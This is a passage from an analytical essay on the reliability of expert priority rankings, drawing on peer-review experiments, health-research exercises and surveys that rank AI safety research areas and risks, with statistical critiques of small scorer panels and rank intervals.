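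Cortes and Lawrence's simulation of accept decisions also predicted more agreement than was observed. With three reviewers per paper, it predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first committee accepted, but the real figure was about 50%. They note that this gap is within the margin of error, since it rests on only about 40 accepted papers, and that their model leaves out discussion among reviewers. The correlation uses all 166 papers, so it is stronger evidence that agreement really was lower than predicted.

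One possible explanation is that reviewers of the same paper influenced one another, or that a committee chose reviewers with similar views for it. Either would make them agree more than reviewers chosen and working independently, and a model fitted to their scores would wrongly attribute the extra agreement to a property of the paper.

### Discussion makes a panel agree with itself

For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 people experienced in reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, and divided them into four panels of eight to 12. The panels reviewed applications from the same pool of 25. Three members of a panel scored each of its applications before the meeting, and the panel then discussed the half with the better scores.

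Agreement was very low before the meetings, when reviewers were working alone. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement, was 0.084 for individual reviewers. If we treat this as the reliability of one reviewer, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.22 for averages of three reviewers. The four panels' average scores had an alpha of 0.23, almost exactly as predicted.

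Discussion then raised the agreement within panels from 0.09 to 0.67 on average, and lowered the agreement between panels from 0.23 to −0.05. One application had preliminary averages of 2.0 in one panel and 3.3 in another, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 worst. After discussion, its final scores, which are multiplied by ten, were 20 and 50. Reviewers had persuaded colleagues on their own panel about what a score meant, but the panels had reached different interpretations.

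It is less certain that agreement fell between panels than that it rose within them. Each panel gave final scores only to the better half of its applications, which are harder to tell apart, and only two applications were discussed by all four panels. In a fairer comparison, using the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

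NeurIPS reviewers also discussed papers, and the correlation between the two committees in 2021 barely changed, from 0.575 for initial scores to 0.586 for final scores. Discussion therefore doesn't always reduce agreement between separate panels, but in both cases it failed to produce the noticeable increase a funder would want.

The CHNRI method has one advantage over workshops. Its scorers work alone, so their scores show how much they really disagree, and we can use this to predict what another panel would do. A workshop's final consensus doesn't show how much its members disagreed.

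### From proposals and papers to research topics

A reviewer reading a grant proposal may find an error in a proof or an earlier paper with the same result, and some of the split decisions at NeurIPS arose because only one committee had noticed such a problem. A panel scoring one-sentence research ideas has no such problems to find, but its members also have less information in common and may imagine quite different studies when they read the same idea.

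How strict individual judges are affects rankings of research topics less than rankings of conference papers. Each paper goes to different reviewers, so one paper may get three strict ones, whereas CHNRI scorers judge nearly the whole list of topics.

Single-scorer reliability allows a rough comparison across these tasks. The last column of the table gives the number of scorers each of two new panels would need for the panels' scores to correlate at 0.90, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

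| Items judged | Single-scorer reliability | Scorers needed per panel |
|---|---|---|
| 25 NIH applications | 0.08 | about 100 |
| 205 ideas on newborn health | 0.16 | about 45 |
| NeurIPS papers (from the correlation between committees) | about 0.3 | about 20 |
| 72 biomedical applications | 0.37 to 0.43 | 12 to 15 |

Experts do not seem to agree more about research topics than about proposals or papers. The CHNRI method gives steadier results than peer review mainly because it uses 45 or more people, while a funder or conference usually uses three.

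The NIH figure is probably too low for ordinary grant review. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, went further and reported no agreement among 43 reviewers on 25 applications. They concluded that an application's outcome depended more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, objected that the sample contained only strong applications, all of which eventually received funding. When nearly all the applications are good, they differ little in quality, which leaves reviewers little to agree on.

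Erosheva and colleagues demonstrated this with 72 applications to another biomedical programme, each with three reviewers. They calculated reliability for the best two applications, the best three, and so on up to all 72. With all of them included, reliability was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they included only the top fifth or fewer, the estimates were low and sometimes exactly zero.

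CHNRI organisers remove badly framed ideas before scoring, so a list of 205 is already a selection, which may be one reason why reliability is only 0.16. The top 20 are an even narrower selection. Two panels could agree fairly well about which ideas belong in the upper half but hardly at all about the order of the best ones.

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement depended on the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, the research area, and other features of the reviews and applications. Several of these factors had statistically significant effects, but most effects were small. Reviewers of the same gender, for instance, disagreed slightly less. Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't follow categories that organisers could balance, which favours simply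 adding scorers.

### Conservation's 100 questions after ten years

One of the few priority lists that a much larger group has reassessed comes from conservation science. In 2008, a workshop of scientists and practitioners, mostly from institutions in western Europe and North America, agreed on 100 questions whose answers would most help to protect biodiversity. About a decade later, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues asked 222 people, about five times as many as had drawn up the list, to rate how relevant the questions were, and reported the results in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*.

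Although the group was larger, each question received only about 22 ratings, because each respondent rated ten questions chosen at random. If the ratings were as reliable as those in the newborn-health exercise, a second survey of the same design would correlate with this one at about 0.81. The real correlation is probably lower, because each question had a different set of raters, so differences in their generosity would not cancel out.

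The reassessment also couldn't show whether the order of the questions had changed, because they had no earlier ranks. Jucker and colleagues instead looked for questions that respondents rated as more relevant than average but that review articles had covered less than average. They found 21, many of them about fresh water, the influence of society on nature, and whether conservation measures work.

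People gave higher ratings to questions on subjects they knew. They rated questions about new technology, such as nanotechnology and genetically modified organisms, as the least relevant, and these were also the least familiar. Weighting the ratings by familiarity barely changed the scores, so the low ratings for technology did not come only from people who knew nothing about it.

Relevance and the number of review articles were weakly correlated (0.29). Jucker and colleagues suggest that researchers may work on the most pressing problems, or that people may rate as pressing whatever researchers already work on. The second explanation fits Yoshida's point that ongoing research influences scores.

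In a 2021 letter, de Gracia objected more strongly to the list itself. He argued that researchers from rich countries dominate exercises that set global conservation priorities, although many of the most urgent problems are in poorer countries. The letter cited the reassessment as an example and called such articles "harmful and inappropriate" until the field has done more to change this. In *Taking steps towards diversifying priority setting research in conservation science*, the reassessment team largely agreed. They conceded that reusing the 100 questions had implicitly legitimised them, and that all 45 team members had worked in Cambridge. But they replied that they had aimed to test a way of re-evaluating old priorities, not to set new ones, and that they were early-career researchers, not an established elite.

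They also defended their survey by comparing relevance scores across regions. Respondents from Africa, South America and Asia (excluding Japan) made up 17% of the total, and their scores correlated at 0.47 with those from Europe, North America and Australia. The reply describes this as broadly consistent.

With a correlation of 0.47, the regions could have the same priorities or quite different ones. The figure covers only questions with at least five respondents from each region, probably about 40 of the 100, judging by the reported significance level. A typical question would have had perhaps six raters from the smaller group and 18 from the larger. Two groups of those sizes from a single population would correlate at about 0.65 if ratings were as reliable as in the newborn-health exercise, and at about 0.52 if single-scorer reliability were only 0.10. With some 40 questions, the observed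 correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way.

Even a perfect correlation would not have fully answered the objection, because respondents could rate only the questions the workshop had chosen. The survey could not show which questions a workshop in Nairobi or Lima would have added.

### People who did not answer

Resampling cannot detect non-response, because it uses only the scores that arrived. The lean that non-response creates is

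b = (1 − p) × (average score of those who replied − average score of those who did not)

where p is the share of invited experts who replied. When p is small, the lean is almost the whole difference between the two groups.

In the pandemic exercise by Song and colleagues, the response rate was only about 4%. If the people who didn't reply would have scored the top idea 0.10 lower on average than those who did, the whole community's score would be about 0.764 instead of 0.860, well below the bootstrap interval's lower limit of 0.805. With a 50% response rate, the same difference would put the community's score at 0.81, just inside the interval.

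The difference probably varies from idea to idea, and so affects the ranking, because people are more willing to spend hours on a questionnaire that covers their own subject. Specialists in pandemic surveillance, for example, may be more willing to score a list with many ideas about surveillance.

Experiments with separate panels don't solve this either, because two panels of volunteers may agree closely while both differ from the people who declined. Both NeurIPS committees consisted of people who had agreed to review, and all of Shekelle's panels came from the same lists of nominated experts. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the people in charge gave feedback on only 99 of the 203 split decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that those who replied had been more diligent reviewers, which might help explain why so many stood by their decisions.

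The 2014 NeurIPS experiment included a comparison similar to the one Yoshida and colleagues proposed between early and late scorers. Reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores, although the reviewers were less confident in them. Cortes and Lawrence had too few papers to tell whether lateness also affected agreement between committees.

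## Whether exact ranks or only broad groups are stable

Statisticians who study league tables of schools and hospitals have argued since the 1990s that small differences in rank usually mean little and that only broad groups can be trusted. The evidence from research priorities mostly supports this view, so the fifth idea on a published list may not be better than the tenth. A funder may still have good reasons to use the order.

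### How a correlation of 0.95 leaves room for change at the top

A rank correlation can be very high while the top of a long list changes, as in the newborn-health simulation. If two rankings of 205 ideas have a Spearman coefficient of 0.95, the squared differences in rank add up to about 71,800, or 350 per idea. The square root of 350 is about 19, so the typical idea sits about 19 places higher or lower in one ranking than in the other.

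A shift of 19 places rarely reverses the order of two ideas ranked 100 places apart, so the overall order changes little. The same shift can easily move an idea from 15th place out of the top 20. Ideas at the very top usually move less because their scores are further apart, but many ideas just below the cut-off could always replace those just above it.

If the scores in both rankings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.95 implies that the top 20s share between 15 and 16 ideas, slightly more than the 14 or 15 that Yoshida and colleagues found with 50 to 55 scorers. The correlation and the top-20 overlap therefore measure much the same noise, so passing both tests is not much more reassuring than passing one.

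Broad groups are far more stable than exact ranks. By the earlier estimate, two new panels of 45 would share only 12 or 13 of their top 20 ideas. But on the same bell-curve assumption, an idea in one panel's top 20 would have less than a 1% chance of landing in the bottom half of the other's list. With panels of 15, the chance would still be only about 3%.

### How closely the scores are packed

In the pandemic exercise by Song and colleagues, the 163 ideas scored from 0.860 down to 0.317, so neighbouring ideas were on average 0.0034 apart. The top idea's 95% interval ran from 0.805 to 0.900, or about 0.0475 either side of its middle. That distance equals 14 places at the average spacing, although the ideas are not evenly spread.

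| Part of the list | Scores | Average gap between neighbours | Places covered by 0.0475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 20th | 0.860 to 0.747 | 0.0059 | 8 |
| 20th to 82nd (the median) | 0.747 to 0.656 | 0.0015 | 32 |
| 82nd to 163rd | 0.656 to 0.317 | 0.0042 | 11 |

The first idea's interval extends just below 0.807, the eighth idea's score. The 20th idea's interval is wider, from 0.676 to 0.806, and covers the scores of the ideas ranked ninth to around 65th. The most closely spaced scores therefore start near the cutoff for a funder with money for 20 projects.

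Each idea received up to 210 answers, from 42 scorers on five criteria. Changing one answer from yes to no lowers an idea's score by about 0.005, which is a drop of about three places for an idea just below the top 20. The paper gives the first-ranked idea a score of 0.860 in its results and 0.863 in its discussion, a difference nearly as large as the average gap between neighbouring ideas.

Song and colleagues argue that their ranking is stable because they had more than 40 scorers and the scorers agreed strongly on the highest-ranked ideas. The agreement is weak evidence of stability, because an idea can get a high average score only if most scorers say yes, which automatically produces high agreement. Their agreement measure runs from a third, when answers are evenly split between yes, no and undecided, to 1, when everyone gives the same answer. If everyone answered yes or no, an average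 score of 0.86 would give an agreement of 0.67, and the median score of 0.656 would give 0.53. The panel can strongly support two ideas without having a settled view of which is better.

### The published intervals are probably too narrow

An idea's overall score averages its scores on five criteria, and the interval around it depends on whether the errors on those criteria are related. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the width of the overall interval is the square root of the sum of the squared criterion widths, divided by five. For the first idea this is

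√(0.195² + 0.195² + 0.269² + 0.225² + 0.179²) / 5 = 0.096

The published interval is 0.095 wide. The same calculation gives 0.101 for the second idea, which equals the published width, and 0.128 for the 20th, where the published width is 0.130. The published intervals are therefore almost exactly as wide as they would be if the errors were unrelated.

The errors are probably related. Someone who likes an idea may answer yes to all five questions about it, and some people are generous or harsh about everything. If either is common, a panel that happens to contain too many enthusiasts will score an idea too highly on all five criteria, and the errors will add up instead of cancelling. With a correlation of 0.3 between one person's answers on different criteria, the first idea's interval would be about 0.14 wide, about 50% wider than if the errors were unrelated. With a perfect correlation,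 it would be 0.21 wide.

Song and colleagues don't explain how they drew their bootstrap samples. If they drew answers separately for each criterion instead of drawing whole scorers, they would have removed any correlation between a scorer's answers on different criteria. The match with unrelated errors suggests they did this, but confirming it would require the raw scores.

In the newborn-health data, scorers from lower-income countries gave higher scores on all five criteria, which offers some support for the idea that some scorers are more generous across criteria. But this gap between groups would by itself create a correlation of only about 0.02. The argument that the intervals are too narrow therefore depends on differences between individual scorers, which are plausible but which neither exercise reported.

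### Overlapping intervals do not test a difference

The first and seventh ideas may differ in priority even though their intervals overlap. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a 2026 guide for researchers, lists inferring a tie from overlap among common errors. Even when different people rate two items, the intervals can overlap while the difference is statistically significant. Two equally wide intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by twice the half-width, but a difference of 1.4 half-widths is already significant.

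The problem is bigger when the same people rate both items, as they do in a CHNRI exercise. *Confidence intervals for two sample means* uses a made-up study in which five people rate something twice, first giving it 7, 3, 4, 2 and 5, then 8, 5, 6, 5 and 7. The averages are 4.2 and 6.2. Their separate 95% intervals, about 1.8 to 6.6 and 4.6 to 7.8, overlap considerably. But every person's rating rose by one to three points, and the interval for the average rise, about 1.1 to 2.9, excludes zero.

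The same approach would work for research ideas. For each scorer, the analyst subtracts one idea's score from the other's, then puts an interval around the average difference. Differences in how generously people score cancel out, so they could make the published intervals too narrow without making the ranking less reliable. Enthusiasm for a particular idea remains in the difference, and if supporters of one idea tend to oppose the other, the difference is less certain than separate intervals suggest.

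The scores of the first- and seventh-ranked ideas in the pandemic exercise differ by 0.052. If their errors are unrelated, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.071, so the order could easily be reversed. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 0.050 and the difference is just statistically significant. We can't determine from the published table which assumption is closer to the truth.

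### Intervals for ranks

A funder would rather know how far an idea's rank could move than how far its score could. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use differences in scores to calculate an interval for a rank. One example ranks five American areas by how well children from poor families do as adults, and Trenton comes third. The method calculates an interval for the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas, making the intervals wide enough that all four are right at once 95% of the time. Linton is reliably above Trenton and Albany reliably below, but Gordon and Jordan could be on either side, so Trenton's rank is somewhere from second to fourth.

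Mogstad and colleagues also construct the set of items that cannot be ruled out of the top places, which is close to what a funder with a fixed budget needs. In the pandemic exercise, an idea can be ruled out of the top 20 only if at least 20 others are reliably better. If the ideas' errors are unrelated, an idea must score about 0.09 below the 20th idea to be reliably worse, so every idea above roughly 0.655, half the list, remains in the set. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 60 ideas remain. Neither figure accounts for the large number of comparisons, and doing so would make the set larger.

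Such sets can make a list look almost useless. A housing programme in Seattle helped poor families move to neighbourhoods it ranked in the top third for children's prospects. According to *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods* (2022), a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, all but two of the county's 397 neighbourhoods could plausibly belong in that third.

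But exact ranks aren't always this uncertain. Mogstad and colleagues found that the best and worst countries in international school tests were fairly clear. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, ranked the same 61 Dutch hospitals on two measures. When they used deaths after surgery on the aorta, the rank intervals covered practically the whole table. When they used the type of operation the hospitals chose, they could exclude 54 of the 61 from first place. Ranks are more certain when the real differences are large compared with the errors.

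Al Mohamad and colleagues use a single number, rankability, for the share of pairs whose true values differ. Their conservative estimates were 0.01 for deaths and 0.36 for the type of operation. CHNRI organisers could report rankability for their own lists, ideally calculated from paired differences.

Bootstrap rank intervals, which give the range of places each idea takes across bootstrap samples, work badly when many ideas are nearly tied. Random error spreads observed scores out more than the true ones, and the bootstrap treats the observed gaps as real, so it finds too few rank reversals. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) concludes that the standard bootstrap gives rank intervals of the right order of magnitude but not the right length. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested a related method on 50 simulated items with errors as large as the true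 differences. Its intervals should have covered all the true ranks 90% of the time but did so less than 2% of the time.

### The chance that an idea belongs in the top ten

The probability of ranking first is often more useful than an interval, because it separates ideas with only a slim chance of coming first from those likely to do so. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, illustrate the calculation with three imaginary clinics whose success rates are 4%, 5% and 6%, each with its own margin of error. A computer draws a plausible true rate for each clinic, ranks the three, and repeats this 10,000 times. The 6% clinic came first in 70% of the draws, the 5% clinic in 21% and the 4% clinic in 9%.

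The table applies the same reasoning to the pandemic exercise, using a bell-curve approximation instead of random draws. It assumes that the ideas' errors are independent of each other and that the ideas between 20th place and the median are evenly spaced. The last column shows the results if the true intervals are 50% wider.

| Published place | Score | Chance of belonging in the top ten | Chance with wider intervals |
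|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | over 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.819 | 80% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.800 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 0.773 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.747 | 10% | 10% |

These figures are rough and, like the bootstrap, less reliable for near ties. They still show that the first idea is secure in the top ten, the tenth has a roughly even chance of belonging there, and the 20th has a small but real chance.

### Cut-offs and tiers

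A funder with money for 20 projects needs a cut-off, and intervals don't provide one. The order is also the panel's best guess. If the errors in the first two ideas' scores are independent, the first has about a 73% chance of really being ahead, which is better than picking at random. Mistakes near the cut-off also matter little by the panel's own standard, because the 20th and 40th ideas probably differ by only about 0.03 in collective optimism.

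This is a good argument for using the scores, but a weaker one for publishing exact places. The calculation showing that a mistake between two ideas would do little harm also shows that the panel has no strong preference between them, so the funder might as well decide on other grounds, such as cost, existing funding or the balance of its portfolio. Listing only one of the ideas hides this choice and may discourage people from working on the other, which the panel rated almost as highly.

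Tiers, or groups of ideas whose scores are too close to order reliably, show where the order could change. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, reached a similar view of schools. After they adjusted exam results for pupils' earlier grades, about two-thirds of the pairs of schools and colleges could not be told apart. They recommended using rankings to pick out institutions at the extremes for further study, rather than to judge individual ones. Marshall and Spiegelhalter studied 52 fertility clinics and could confidently place all 18 whose success rates differed significantly from the national average in the top or bottom half, but could confidently place only six in the top or bottom quarter.

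*International university rankings* describes two rules for drawing up tiers. The first puts an item in the top tier only if the lower end of its interval is above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, seven of the pandemic ideas would qualify, but only three would if the intervals were 50% wider. The second rule compares each interval with a benchmark such as the average, and puts items clearly above it in the top tier, items clearly below it in the bottom tier and the rest in the middle. With the median score of 0.656 as the benchmark, all of the published top 20 would be in the top tier, and 18 would remain there with the wider intervals. The second rule is much less sensitive to error in the intervals, but also less selective. If all 163 ideas were equally good, about four would reach the top tier by chance.

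An idea near the edge of a tier can change tiers as easily as it can cross a cut-off. Organisers can reduce this problem by putting the edge at a wide gap in the scores. The widest gap in the pandemic top 20 is between the tenth idea (0.800) and the 11th (0.773), yet there is still about a one in four chance that the 11th is really better. A gap that organisers notice only after scoring may also be an accident of who replied, so they should choose the rule for drawing tiers before they see the scores.

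## What surveys of AI safety researchers can support at their present size

AI safety is a young field that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Its funders want rankings for the same reasons health funders do, but far fewer people are qualified to score the research. The first ranking to cover the field's technical side comes from a survey with 53 scorers. That is within the 45 to 55 that CHNRI organisers aim for, but each scorer judged only about a tenth of the list, so a typical research area got about five ratings.

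### How the 2025 survey worked

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. They started from a published review of safety problems in large language models, revised the list with about 15 experts, and left out governance and policy.

The survey team invited 515 researchers, mainly the first authors of papers the team had picked as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area, a response rate of 10.3%, although the paper gives 10.6%. About half of those who described their backgrounds worked in academia, and only one worked in government.

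Scorers first chose the categories that matched their expertise. They then rated the areas in those categories by how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

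An area's "promise" is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. Adding the two averages instead would hardly change the order near the top.

The importance scale has a ceiling because it measures how sure people are that an area passes a threshold, not how much harm the research would prevent. Two areas can both average 5 even if research in one would prevent ten times as much harm as research in the other.

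The 53 scorers made 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale, which left 76. This removed every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. Their absence therefore doesn't show that experts thought them unimportant.

### Three or four scorers at the top

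The table shows the five highest-ranked areas, with the number of scorers in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
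| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluating hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

One person could have changed this order by giving a score one point lower. Two of the three scorers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations must have rated their importance 5, and the third 4. If one of them had given a point less, the average importance would have been 4.33 and the promise 18.8, and the area would have ranked fifth instead of second. Forecasting would have dropped from first to third if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it 4 instead of 5.

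The minimum number of ratings matters even more. If O'Brien and colleagues had required at least five ratings on each scale, only monitoring AI agents would have stayed in the top five. Detecting hidden abilities in models and three areas concerning interactions among AI agents would have replaced the other four.

The published top 15 also doesn't follow its own rule that an area must average at least 4 on both scales. Two of the 15 average 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. The areas ranked 16th and 19th in the full results meet the rule and should have replaced them.

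More scorers help, but not enough to settle the ranking. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden abilities, more than for any other area, and they agreed closely. The area's promise score is 18.6, and the published variances give a 95% interval of about 17.0 to 20.2 if errors on the two scales are unrelated. That interval includes the scores of the areas ranked third to 16th.

The interval is much wider where experts disagree. Research on AI architectures whose safety can be proved, which twelve people rated, ranked 45th with a promise score of 13.1. Its interval, from about 8.2 to 18.0, covers the scores of the areas ranked 11th to 71st.

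### Why few scorers produce extreme averages

If each scorer is equally likely to give an area a 4 or a 5, the chance that all of them give it a 5 is 1 in 8 with three scorers and about 1 in 65,000 with 16. When many areas are equally good, those with few scorers will therefore tend to rank at the top and bottom of the list.

The survey's results fit this pattern. The eight areas with only three importance ratings ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76. The highest and lowest averages on both scales all came from areas with three ratings. Areas with three or four importance ratings made up 13 of the 20 areas in the top ten and bottom ten, but only 16 of the 56 in between.

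Chance is probably not the whole explanation. Four of the five lowest-ranked areas with three ratings are about the mathematics of why neural networks learn, and experts could reasonably doubt that such research would quickly prevent severe harm. But the same three people may have rated all four areas, in which case three other theorists could have produced a quite different result.

An earlier estimate from the newborn-health data suggests that the rankings of two separate panels of five would correlate at about 0.49. At that correlation, the panels' top 15s from a list of 76 areas would share six or seven areas, compared with three by chance. This is a rough guide for surveys of AI researchers, who may agree more or less than health experts do.

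### Specialists judging their own areas

Scorers in the 2025 survey chose which categories to score, whereas CHNRI scorers judge most of the list. The survey's ranking therefore compares areas judged by different panels, and a slightly more generous panel can move its areas up many places. An area that averaged 4.25 on both scales ranked ninth, while areas that averaged 3.75 on both ranked 35th and 36th.

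Four of the top five areas came from two categories. Three of them, the evaluations of weapons dangers, deception and hacking, belong to one category and had three or four scorers each, probably mostly the same people. The fourth, forecasting, belongs to a category on how language models learn and reason, and also had three or four scorers. Perhaps seven or eight people therefore put four areas in the top five.

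Scorers may also favour the work they do themselves. O'Brien and colleagues raise this possibility but could not check it because the responses were anonymous. Some evidence suggests the bias isn't universal. The six areas in the category on theory and provable safety, each rated by 10 to 12 people, ranked from 45th to 72nd. These people may have been less attached to their field than other scorers were, or stricter.

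Comparisons within a category avoid much of this problem. About ten people rated the promise of five ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot easily check. Debate, in which models criticise one another's reasoning and a person judges, scored 14.4, and training on feedback from other AI systems scored 8.7. Nearly the same people rated both, so differences in how generously people rate can't explain the gap.

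In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 52 of the 53 scorers also rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. This is a weak signal for funders, although O'Brien and colleagues call it strong. Scorers chose categories they knew and rated about ten areas each, so almost all of them could be expected to find at least one area in their own field worth funding.

### Which findings hold up better than the order

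O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts favour practical work on evaluating and monitoring AI systems. This finding holds up better than the order of the areas because it doesn't depend on one small group. Among the 37 areas with at least seven importance ratings, the top ten still includes monitoring agents, detecting hidden abilities, improving evaluation methods, and evaluating what agents can do with tools. Between 9 and 16 people rated each of these four areas, which span more than one category.

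The case for research on interacting AI agents is weaker. Four such areas are also among those ten, but about seven people rated each of them, probably the same seven, so one group's generous ratings could have put all four there.

Another fairly solid finding is that security work is important but hard to advance with $10 million. The gap between importance and tractability was largest for controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Four people rated this area, giving it an average of 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Securing the supply chain of hardware and software averaged 4.57 for importance among seven people and 3.00 for tractability among six of them. Six of the nine areas with the largest gaps are in security. Almost exactly the same people rated each area on both scales, so any general tendency to give high scores largely cancels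 out. The security gaps could shrink if the question allowed for $100 million or ten years.

The low ranking of theory is less secure. Only three people scored the areas on the mathematics of deep learning, and those who rated provable safety disagreed strongly. Importance ratings for provably safe architectures averaged 3.92 but typically differed from that average by about 1.6 points, partly because some scorers consider the work vital and others don't.

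An appendix to the survey lists the areas with the most and least agreement. The five areas with the most agreement are all in the top 15 and, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, concern evaluation, monitoring or detection. As in the pandemic exercise, high averages leave little room for disagreement, so the agreement is not separate evidence that these areas deserve their high ranks. Five of the ten areas with the most disagreement concern hardware, data centres or proving that systems are safe, and two more concern understanding the inner workings of models.

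O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They got fewer responses than they had hoped for, and describe the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They also say that machine-learning academics, a large share of the panel, may have favoured popular topics, and that their definitions put long-term or expensive research at a disadvantage. Scorers suggested 16 research directions that were not on the list. In the abstract of *Expert Survey* for ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, the team nevertheless presents the ranking as a possible basis for allocating resources.

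They also proposed a continuously updated survey, since models that reason at length had already raised new problems by the time their survey closed. No repeat seems to have appeared by December 2026, so nobody has tested directly how much of the ranking a new panel would reproduce.

### A security agenda with 14 scorers

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a second ranking. It comes mainly from researchers at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, an American research institute. Its summary mentions more than 20 experts, but only 14 people, all workshop attendees, rated the importance of 68 projects. Another seven estimated how much effort the projects would take.

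The workshop participants rated importance from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in their scoring guide, so a 5 counts for ten times as much as a 4. The top project, a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems, averaged 46.89. With whole-number ratings, this average is possible only if nine people rated the project, with four giving it 5, two 4, two 3 and one 2. If one of the four had given it 4 instead of 5, the project would have averaged 36.89 and come seventh.

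The conversion also changed the order. On the original scale, the deterrence strategy averaged 4.0 and confidential computing, which protects models and data inside secure hardware while they are in use, averaged 4.36. All 11 people who rated confidential computing gave it 4 or 5, but it ranked fourth after the conversion.

Gekker and colleagues published a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness, which they calculated as

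cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

In the published scores, only one project, on auditing the security of AI companies and systems, is in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. Two top tens drawn at random from the 68 projects would share one or two on average. Confidential computing scored only 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective project, a hub of security guidance, scored 2.29 but had an importance score of just 8.75. Changing the criterion affected the ranking much more than changing the weights did in the WHO exercise on preterm birth.

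Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small, that they recruited through professional networks, and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. They also disclose that Irregular sells services the agenda recommends, such as red-teaming (simulated attacks) and audits. Independent reviewers checked the paper with this in mind. The experts scored the projects, but the organisers drew up the initial list of 60, chose the scale and counted the existing efforts.

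### A survey of 272 experts that ranks risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had far more scorers. In this three-round Delphi survey, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts from 37 countries judged how severe the harm from 24 risks would be by 2030, and 214 of them finished every round. As in the 2025 survey, people rated only the subjects they knew, but each risk still had between 34 and 163 scorers.

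The five risks rated most severe are nearly tied. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, concentration of power scored 3.47, and false information scored 3.44. Ranking competition second and false information fifth would suggest a larger difference than the 0.05 points between them.

The study also shows how much a ranking can change when experts judge the whole list instead of only their own subjects. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name the three risks that worried them most. The five risks named most often included three of the five rated most severe, compared with about one expected by chance. But overreliance on AI systems ranked eighth for worry and 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry about prominent risks outside their field, or about harms that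 the severity scale missed. The two questions also differed, so we can't attribute the whole change to who answered.

Only 34 people scored environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. It was one of only five risks that scorers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Specialists in environmental harm may know more about it than other people do, or they may worry more about their own subject.

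Saeri and colleagues did not rank research or ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. A severe risk may be a poor target for funding if nobody has a promising way to study it, and cheap work on a lesser risk may be worth funding.

### Can any two exercises be matched?

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, produced priorities of a different kind when it surveyed national security professionals between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Of these, 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three threats. According to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, a very different panel from the machine-learning researchers in the 2025 survey.

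*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out points of broad agreement about research. Its organisers sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants in a conference, then revised it over several rounds of feedback. As with a James Lind Alliance workshop, there are no individual scores to reanalyse.

| Exercise | People | Items | Basis of the result | Scorers per item |
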